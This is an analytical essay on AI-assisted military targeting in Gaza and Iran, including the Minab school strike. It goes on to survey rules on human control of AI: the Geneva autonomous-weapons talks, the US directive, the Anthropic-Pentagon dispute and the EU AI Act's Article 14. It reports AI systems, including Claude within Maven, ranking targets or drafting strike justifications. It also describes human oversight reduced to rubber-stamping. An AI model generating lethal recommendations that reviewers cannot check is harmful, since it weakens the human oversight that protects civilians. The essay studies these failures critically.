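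The 90 percent figure may also have been too favourable. The sample tested affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its armed wing. One source said that the training data had included civil defence workers, which made the program more likely to mark other civilians. The threshold also moved. B. said that his superiors constantly demanded more targets, and that the army attacked people with lower scores on days when there were too few. If, for example, a lower threshold added 5,000 names to the 37,000 and half of the new ones were wrong, overall accuracy would fall only from 90 to about 85 percent, which would hide the much higher error rate among the added names.

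The army could also bomb the wrong person when the file named the right one. If a militant gave his phone to a son or brother, the army would track and bomb whoever was carrying it. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened this way. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered his family's home. The army sometimes bombed the home after he had left, because nobody had checked that he was still there.

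Most of the civilian deaths the officers described would have happened even if the army had identified every target correctly. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted an attack on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. Suppose 100 strikes each kill the marked person and ten civilians in the house, and ten of the marked people are also civilians, for a total of 1,010 civilian deaths. Correct identification would prevent ten of the strikes and save 110 civilians, but the other 900 would still die because commanders had decided to bomb junior militants at home.

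The IDF, Israel's military, rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and that it assessed expected civilian harm separately for each strike.

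Published evidence contradicts part of this denial. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, explained a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The tool was trained on a set of known militants and a much larger set of people whose status nobody had confirmed. The army therefore could not count false alarms from this data alone and would have had to check a sample by hand, as Abraham's sources say it did.

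The presentation is good evidence that the army had such a tool before the war, but it does not show how carefully officers used it afterwards. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army had a tool that worked like "Where's Daddy?", but could not document when or where the army used its targeting tools. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully assess the reports without access to the systems.

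The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the army described its rules and the officers described what they did in practice. The army also didn't specify in its public statement what an "independent examination" has to include. The officers' testimony is detailed and broadly consistent, but the six who chose to speak to a journalist may not represent every unit or every month of the war.

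### Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, with Google as a partner. Military Times reports that the project was started because satellites, drones and other sensors were producing more data than analysts could examine. Google left in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir, an American data company, took a leading role.

People often confuse two things called "Maven". One is a set of computer-vision algorithms that detect objects in pictures and video. The other is Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform that combines data from many sources on a map and helps staff choose targets and weapons. Staff can process a strike through the platform even if no algorithm has recognised anything in a picture.

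In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, describes the limits of its early algorithms. An experienced drone analyst can tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries. Microsoft found such distinctions too hard for its software and settled for two categories, people and vehicles, although the military had hoped to distinguish men, women and children.

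A 2019 attack in Syria shows that detecting a vehicle does not establish who is in it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the attack, drawing on Manson's book. During the raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off a third man's arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim.

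Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. If an analyst can examine 100 objects in the time the software takes to examine 1,000, the analyst identifies 84 correctly and the software 600, but someone then has to find the software's 400 errors. In laboratory experiments, aids this unreliable often did more harm than good, though the experiments mostly involved simpler judgements.

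These figures are at least two years older than the war with Iran, and Manson says the algorithms improved after 2022, when the United States used them to find Russian equipment for Ukraine. The figures also measure object recognition, which is only a small part of judging whether a fixed building is a lawful target.

A system's confidence estimate may not help reviewers decide what to check. In 2021 a US Air Force general described a different, experimental targeting program that was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence. Busy reviewers would naturally focus on the cases the program marked as doubtful and miss most of its errors.

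### The first day in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

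The pace of the attacks was a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds. This doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because planners had chosen many of the sites in advance and several teams could work at once. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, gave a more direct indication. He said planning about 1,000 targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had taken 50 to 100 people six months, whereas in this war one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. Even working twelve hours a day without a break, that person would have had about five minutes per target. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and other people may have reviewed the same targets. But if his figure is roughly right, the person preparing the list had little time to question the targets on it.

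Maven also used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes, but Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes it as scanning and summarising documents. The difference matters for the lawyers' review because a lawyer who receives a finished argument for an attack has to notice what it leaves out, and may be more inclined to accept it than one who has to build the argument from the evidence.

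Speed also had benefits outside targeting. The head of the Air Force's special operations command said that, with AI, warnings of threats reached aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. Taking evasive action on a false warning often does little harm, unlike a mistaken strike, which nobody can undo.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls it the war's deadliest reported strike. There is no final count of the dead. A local prosecutor reported 156, including 120 schoolchildren, and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Iranian state media reported 168, and Iranian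 authorities told the New York Times at least 175.

The school building had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite pictures show a wall separating it from the base by about 2017, and painted walls and a football pitch in 2018. The school had its own website. According to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch, Centcom officers created the coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

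According to Bloomberg reporting in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), an analyst noticed the change as early as 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The military therefore had the right information for almost seven years, but in a place where the people choosing targets would not see it.

No published evidence supports the simplest way AI could have contributed to the strike, which is that an algorithm mistook the school for a military building. In March 2026, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people. They thought the compound had probably been on a list analysts had built over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Without comparing old and new pictures, those reviewers would have had little reason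 to doubt the record. The sources thought AI might have caught the mistake, because software can compare satellite images pixel by pixel.

In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that they also blamed old intelligence, but that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. It was unclear why the staff expected this. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault.

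These accounts are compatible, because the software could have worked exactly as Palantir designed it while staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was good. That would be the same kind of error that the students in Skitka's experiment made when they missed events their aid did not flag. But the officials did not say publicly that the people who reviewed the school expected the software to warn them about bad data. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that should rule it out. Someone familiar with the work said the function had already found anomalies, but nobody has published a test of whether it would have flagged the school.

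Maven may have affected the strike in another way. The officials said staff fed the site into the system with other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. They also said the software had cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. The White House had demanded an overwhelming attack, which left less time to finalise the targets. Without the software, commanders would probably have attacked fewer sites that day, but a prominent naval compound might have been on a shorter list too.

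The Pentagon had also removed people who might have questioned the target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut many of the teams working to reduce civilian harm, shrinking them by about 90 percent, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. These teams map where civilians live and work and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Their review was usual but not required, and none of them reviewed the Minab site. At half an hour per target, ten people could have reviewed 1,000 targets in 50 hours each, while one person would have needed 500 hours. The officials did not know whether such a review would have exposed the error.

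A UN fact-finding mission reported the most recent official findings on 17 September 2026. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by attacking indiscriminately. The mission concluded that American forces acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* adds that the mission considered the school the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile meant for the base. The findings are not legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected them.

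According to The Straits Times, the mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Officials cited by Bloomberg described a fixed naval facility with an old label. Both accounts could be true, but they imply different failures of review. Staff could have checked a fixed building at any time in the preceding years, whereas a report about a commander's movements might have left them only hours to check it.

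The Pentagon had not released its own investigation by late September, although officials said it had been almost complete for months. Cooper told Congress in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In July President Trump said he doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. More than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon in March whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. Only unnamed officials have answered those questions in published accounts.

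### Early Maven use in Somalia

Airwars studied whether Maven had changed the number of civilians harmed in an earlier war in Somalia, where US forces began using it at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Namir Shabibi published the study with The Intercept in November 2026. The United States keeps secret which strikes used the algorithms, so Shabibi could not compare strikes with and without them and instead related civilian harm to the date Maven was introduced. The study found that harm increased, and it found no evidence that the technology had reduced it.

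The second part of that finding is easier to defend. It is reasonable to ask people who promised that AI would protect civilians for evidence, and none has come from Somalia. It is much harder to show that Maven caused the increase, because the air campaign expanded at about the same time. Common Dreams cites a count of 48 US airstrikes during Barack Obama's eight years as president, or six a year, and 63 in 2019 alone. Even if Maven had halved the civilian deaths per strike, the yearly total would still have been about five times as high.

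Comparing deaths per strike would remove the effect of the number of strikes, but not the effects of changes in whom the United States attacked, where, or under what rules. Ideally, researchers would compare Somalia with a similar war where the United States had not deployed Maven, but it deployed Maven in Iraq and Syria in the same month as in Somalia.

The casualty figures are also in dispute. The Intercept (2020) reports that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of attacks in Somalia, a woman and a child killed by a strike in April 2018. Yet the command's internal documents recorded allegations of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019. Airwars estimates that US forces have killed between 92 and 167 civilians in Somalia since 2007. Nobody could detect a trend from the military's figures, and the trend in Airwars's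 figures depends on reports from places that investigators can rarely visit.

### Accuracy, speed and the value of review

Supporters of these systems point to the mistakes people make without them. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. Manson reports that a colonel leading Project Maven won over the heads of Clarifai, a start-up that worked on it, by arguing that AI would make attacks more precise. People also bring anger to the work. B. said that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But he added that the machine's coldness had made the killing easier.

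Critics think the speed of these systems turns review into a formality. In a book about AI and targeting, the commander of Unit 8200 called people a "bottleneck" in both finding targets and approving them. A commentary in War on the Rocks instead describes human judgement as a safeguard that operational pressure increasingly pushes aside. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that approval by a person might not be enough to keep decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Brennan, who stresses the military benefits, also argues that analysts must know when to question a recommendation.

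Both sides can be right about accuracy and still disagree about the result, because software can lower the error rate and still lead to more mistaken strikes. Suppose a military carries out 300 strikes prepared by hand, and 2 percent, or six, hit the wrong target. If software halves the error rate but lets the military carry out 1,000 strikes, ten hit the wrong target. A supporter can reply that more strikes may end a war sooner and save lives overall. Cooper said that the United States had achieved its objectives in Iran in less than 40 days, but nobody knows how long a slower campaign would have lasted or how many civilians it would have killed.

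If software prepares a target list in minutes instead of hours, analysts could use the time saved to look at new pictures, search for schools on the internet and telephone whoever recorded a change. In Minab these checks would probably have been enough. Commanders in both wars seem to have used much of the time to attack more targets instead. Other commanders could choose differently, but the pressure B. described to produce targets existed before analysts began checking any of them.

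### Records that could settle the dispute

Several of these disagreements persist because governments have kept the relevant records secret.

| Open question | Evidence so far | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| How carefully did officers check the people Lavender marked? | Testimony from six unnamed officers, and an official denial | Logs of what each reviewer opened and for how long, with the target's score and the threshold that day |
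| Were 90 percent of them militants? | Testimony about an unpublished sample | The sample, the definition of a militant, and later checks at other thresholds |
| Did AI contribute to the Minab strike? | Unnamed officials, and a denial by Palantir | The Pentagon's full report, and Maven's record of how the site became a recommended target |
| Did Maven change civilian harm in Somalia? | Casualty estimates and the date Maven arrived | A list of the strikes that used it, with the military's investigation of each |

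Some of this material eventually becomes public. More than five years after the 2018 strike that killed the woman and child, The Intercept (2023) published the Pentagon's investigation of it.

Logs would still not show whether an officer had examined a file, because it can stay open for eight minutes while the officer looks at something else. A military could measure review quality more directly by putting proposals it knows to be wrong into an exercise and counting how many the reviewers reject. Anthropic ran this kind of test on people supervising its programming agent, and most of them approved the dangerous command. A targeting exercise would need to include a school with an outdated label and a phone that has changed hands, and give reviewers as many proposals as they would face on the first day of a war.

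## Rules on human control of weapons and high-risk AI, 2023 to 2026

The rules on autonomous weapons that governments have been drafting in Geneva would not cover the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each target in Gaza. They concern weapons that attack without anyone approving the strike, and his role was to approve strikes. The general law of war applies to him, but it sets no minimum time for checking a machine's proposal. The European Union's AI Act specifies in much more detail what a person checking a machine's output must be able to do, but it excludes military use.

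### The Geneva draft of December 2025

In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to agree within three years on elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). They added "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met for ten days a year, and its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept and revised a single working draft. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes the human role in some detail, on the understanding that no part was agreed until the whole text was.

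The draft characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand, so a munition programmed to attack any radar of a certain type is autonomous. The person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

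Weapons that only damage equipment can count too, despite the word "lethal". Most states wanted to delete that word, but China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

A weapon has to perform all three tasks to qualify as autonomous. If an analyst identifies a convoy and a munition then selects and attacks one lorry in it, a government could claim that the weapon is not autonomous because a person did the identifying. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that a few observers at an online meeting in January objected to the word "identify" and did not think the sentence about parameters solved the problem.

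The draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also prohibits using one if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. For the remaining weapons, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep their use and effects lawful. States "should" ensure this through five main measures:

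- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission
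- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself
- a defined perimeter, with military objects as the only targets

The limits follow the reasoning that Article 36 and the Red Cross had developed by 2016, but the draft gives no figures for them. On the road described earlier, a one-minute search would probably meet no civilians and a one-hour search would almost certainly meet some, yet both are limited in duration. A commander would still have to work out which one satisfies the law, and another government would have trouble proving the commander wrong.

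A cap on engagements also protects people by limiting how often a weapon can repeat an unnoticed mistake. If a munition confuses buses with military lorries, a cap of one means it can hit at most one bus. But if the commander sets the cap for each weapon separately, fifty munitions with one engagement each could hit fifty buses before anyone reviewed the first strike, so the limit has to cover the whole operation. The draft refers to the scale of the operation, which supports that reading.

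The measure on deactivation is weaker than it looks because it joins its two options with "and/or". A munition that destroys itself an hour after launch could comply even if nobody can call it back during that hour.

Under other parts of the draft, states should test weapons in realistic simulations, train commanders and operators in what the weapons can and cannot do, and provide interfaces that people can understand. They should also prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". This bias matters even for weapons that need no approval, because a commander may launch a weapon on the recommendation of planning software, and an operator with a veto may not use it because the weapon has usually been right. The draft suggests no method for reducing the bias, so a state could hold a lecture on the subject and claim to have complied, although the experiments on pilots and students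 found that instructions to be careful had little or no effect.

According to Acheson, some observers complained that the draft treated legal reviews, testing and training as recommendations when they should be obligations. Others objected to the word "significantly" in the measure on mission parameters, and to a paragraph that let states keep a few prohibited weapons for training and developing countermeasures. The chair had taken that exception from the treaty on cluster munitions but, as one participant pointed out, had omitted the reporting duties that go with it.

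### The report of September 2026

The United States had never favored the term "human control". In 2025 its delegates said that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term that humanitarian law did not require, and they opposed treating judgment and control as a single standard (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). In March 2026, when more than 70 states supported a binding standard, the US delegation rejected "human control" altogether and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, 2026).

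The last session began on 31 August. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger one, and in particular to keep its paragraph on the human role. On 3 September the chair circulated a revision without the paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he told delegates that some states rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties, so he had left the paragraph for later negotiations. Switzerland called the revised text the minimum basis for going forward and warned against cutting more.

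The delegations cut more, then adopted the final report by consensus, on 4 September according to the chair and in the early hours of 5 September according to Human Rights Watch. The two dates probably differ because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", which lets diplomats work past a deadline without officially missing it. The UN's disarmament office lists the official text as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA (2026)).

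The table compares the December draft with the outcome, relying mainly on Human Rights Watch's account of the cuts and on the delegates' statements.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Outcome in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgment |
| Law it must serve | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
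| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
| Stages of a weapon's life | Design, development and use | No references to design and development |
| Making and transferring unlawful weapons | States shall refrain | The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | No reference, though a later draft included them | No reference |

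Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to a group of states that included Russia and the United States. Austria told a preparatory meeting the following week that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. France also listed subjects that were missing or needed more work, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on how a system can change its own mission, and technical standards for testing, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

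In the new phrase, "human" describes only the judgment. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that people exercise the control (United Nations). Italy's delegate added that people may exercise it directly or indirectly, which would allow a commander to exercise control by setting limits before launch. The new word order may have helped the United States agree. Six months after rejecting "human control", the US delegation praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment as a critical advance.

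The references to design and development may be the most serious loss, because an operator cannot supply control that the designers left out. At Tempe, engineers had written the one-second delay into the car's software long before the driver looked away. Patriot's classification rules were also in place before its crews reached Iraq. The cut is only partial, since the chair said the report contains measures for various stages of a weapon's life and requires that people be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects.

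That last requirement also partly covers what the missing words "predictable" and "explainable" would have added. One delegation had argued that such terms have separate technical meanings, and that what matters is whether a system is predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment (United Nations). This argument is sensible but limited, because although engineers can measure how often a weapon behaves as they expected, they have no agreed measure of whether a commander understands it.

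The outcome is fairly strict in one respect. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair put on record hours before the adoption that the group had understood its characterisation to depend on what a system can do, not the purpose for which it was designed. On that reading, a Patriot battery would seem to count even when its crew approved every launch, because it also has an automatic mode. The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation of vehicles that officers pick out themselves. The weapon is autonomous if they instead give it a category, such as any military lorry, and it finds the lorries.

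Turkey then stated for the record that it would join the consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law. In its reading, the references did not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, and each "must" in the text was a reminder of obligations a state already had. Turkey also noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks, and opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

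Turkey's understanding doesn't bind the other states, and Austria or Switzerland could read the same paragraphs more strictly. But the report needed Turkey's consent, so nobody can claim that all 128 parties accepted a new duty. If Turkey is right, "control and human judgment" means only what humanitarian law already required, which states had disagreed about for more than a decade.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

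By September, 76 states wanted to negotiate a binding instrument. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, about 55 percent of its members, but any one party can block a decision there.

At the September meeting, Russia said that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. It accepted that human control is important, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of control. The United States asked for a mandate of several years, more meeting days and subgroups of legal and technical experts. It also wanted states to describe voluntarily how they apply the law to these weapons, which could reveal good and bad practice but would not oblige any state to change what it does.

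The states seeking a treaty thought they had discussed the subject long enough. Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would settle none of the open questions. Panama doubted the value of repeating ten years of talks, and proposed at most five meeting days if the group would only repeat them. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. India preferred to keep deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology.

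The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted negotiations in 2027 and two rules that the draft lacked (ICRC, 2026). One would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The other would restrict all other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A school becomes a military objective only if, for example, troops are using it as a barracks. A sensor may recognise a tank by its shape, but a school's shape doesn't show whether troops are inside. The second rule would therefore limit autonomous weapons to targets whose status is less likely to change between launch and attack, though a weapon could still mistake a bus for a tank.

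The conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations but failed to get agreement (CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). The conference's Swiss president said some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The parties instead gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol (A News).

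Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but admitted that the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC expressed regret at a missed opportunity. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

The new mandate is a small but real step, because the group previously had to list elements of an instrument and now has to produce the instrument itself. Yet the states that removed words in September can do so again in 2028 and insist that the result be voluntary. The obvious alternative is to take the talks outside the CCW, as campaigners against antipersonnel mines did in the 1990s. The UN General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus, had already asked the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations", and in October 2026, 163 states in one of its committees supported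 a resolution calling for negotiations. A treaty made there would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia and the United States probably wouldn't. South Africa wants negotiations but advised against moving them, because the CCW includes the major military powers.

### The American directive and the dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department's directive still contains the most specific rules on autonomy for American forces. The January 2023 revision kept the standard of "appropriate" human judgment and mostly changed procedure. It tied the directive to the department's ethical principles for AI, set up a working group to advise the officials who review unusual weapons, and gave the military's part in those reviews to the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs instead of the chairman. It also added an exemption from senior review for supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed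 vehicles or vessels and attack only equipment.

In May 2026, an analysis published by the Lieber Institute at West Point still treated the directive as the foundation of American policy. The standard is deliberately flexible, so a system that shoots down drones under heavy attack may need less human input at the time than a loitering munition over a city. On this view, a rigid rule would slow crews down against enemies who do not accept one.

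The analysis also questions how well the flexible standard would survive a long war. It cites the reported 20-second checks in Gaza as a sign that judgment can become nominal when a system produces more targets than people can examine. It suggests minimum review procedures, clearer explanations from the systems, and stricter control for the riskiest functions. The United States could adopt all of these without accepting the phrase "meaningful human control". The department issues the directive itself, so it could add or remove a minimum review requirement at any time.

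The department's dispute with Anthropic, whose language model Claude was used within Maven, was partly about that freedom. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on access for "any lawful use". It then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security. OpenAI made a separate agreement with the Pentagon that referred to the existing policy on human control.

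Anthropic challenged the designation in court, along with a parallel one made under a different law. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

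These rulings concern the designation and do not settle how much human control a weapon needs. A contractual limit would have bound the department even if it later relaxed its directive, and a supplier may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable. But a company answers to its owners, not to voters, and a commander can't base plans on a tool that the supplier might restrict during a war. A law passed by Congress would bind the department without giving a company that power.

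### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its strictest demands on "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or identifies them by their faces, as well as safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it would apply to an army's facial recognition program if the police later used it.

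Article 14 obliges the company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
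- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

These provisions cover every one of the four things an operator needs except time, which neither article specifically mentions. A recruiter who has to review 400 rejected applications in an afternoon may understand the software perfectly and have full power to overrule it, but still has well under a minute for each person. A court might decide that such oversight isn't effective, or that the employer failed to support the recruiter. The recruiter would have a stronger position if the text explicitly required enough time for review.

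The supplier's duty is also modest here, since it only has to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a poor defence, because even the best-trained students in Skitka's experiment often followed wrong instructions.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement where they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the most likely uses.

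The value of a second verifier depends heavily on whether the two people judge "separately". Suppose a system scans 100,000 passers-by and wrongly matches one in a thousand, or 100 people. If each verifier wrongly accepts 20 percent of false matches, one verifier would let 20 through. Two who judge independently would let through four, because 0.2 × 0.2 is 0.04. If the second sees the first one's answer and always agrees, 20 people would still be wrongly stopped. Even verifiers who work separately may both be fooled by the same close resemblance, so the true figure would lie between four and 20.

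The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. Before those dates, no authority can enforce Article 14 against companies.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

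Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. All relied on people to catch the algorithm's mistakes, and he concluded from research on human judgment that people mostly can't do this.

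Green's larger complaint is that the rules do harm by legitimising flawed systems. Instead of defending a doubtful algorithm, an agency can point to the official who reviews its output, and the public feels safer than it should. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the official. The law thus helps create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Whether he is right about a particular rule depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose officials handling 10,000 benefit claims by hand would wrongly reject 500, while an algorithm would wrongly reject 1,000. An overseer who caught 30 percent of the algorithm's wrongful rejections would leave 700. If the agency was going to use the algorithm anyway, requiring an overseer prevents 300 wrongful rejections. If the agency could adopt the algorithm only because an overseer made it acceptable, the requirement results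 in 200 more wrongful rejections than handling the claims by hand.

Green's evidence for the first part of his argument, that reviewers mostly can't catch errors, is strong, but they sometimes can. The West Point cadets, for example, rejected most of the bad advice they received. Reviewers also do things that have little to do with catching errors, such as listening to an applicant whose circumstances the software has no field for. A rule that removed reviewers would lose this too.

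Defenders of the AI Act can also reply that Article 14 is only one of its requirements. High-risk systems must meet separate standards for accuracy, data quality and risk management, so a supplier can't lawfully use human oversight as a substitute for a working product. This answers Green only as far as regulators enforce those other standards. The Geneva texts are less reassuring because the report's elements aren't binding and the references to reliability have been removed.

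Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts most of that diagnosis and tries to repair the institution around the overseer. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he proposes that organisations plan for overseers who are incompetent or have bad incentives, much as constitutions plan for bad officials. For example, overseers would have to justify their decisions, and others could review those decisions.

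Green proposes a similar remedy. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it before the agency adopted it. The demand for evidence would be easy to add to the rules described here. Article 14 requires suppliers to make oversight possible, but doesn't require anyone to test it by planting errors in a system's output and counting how many the overseers find. Public approval is much harder to arrange for a secret targeting program, although a legislative committee with security clearance could examine the test results.
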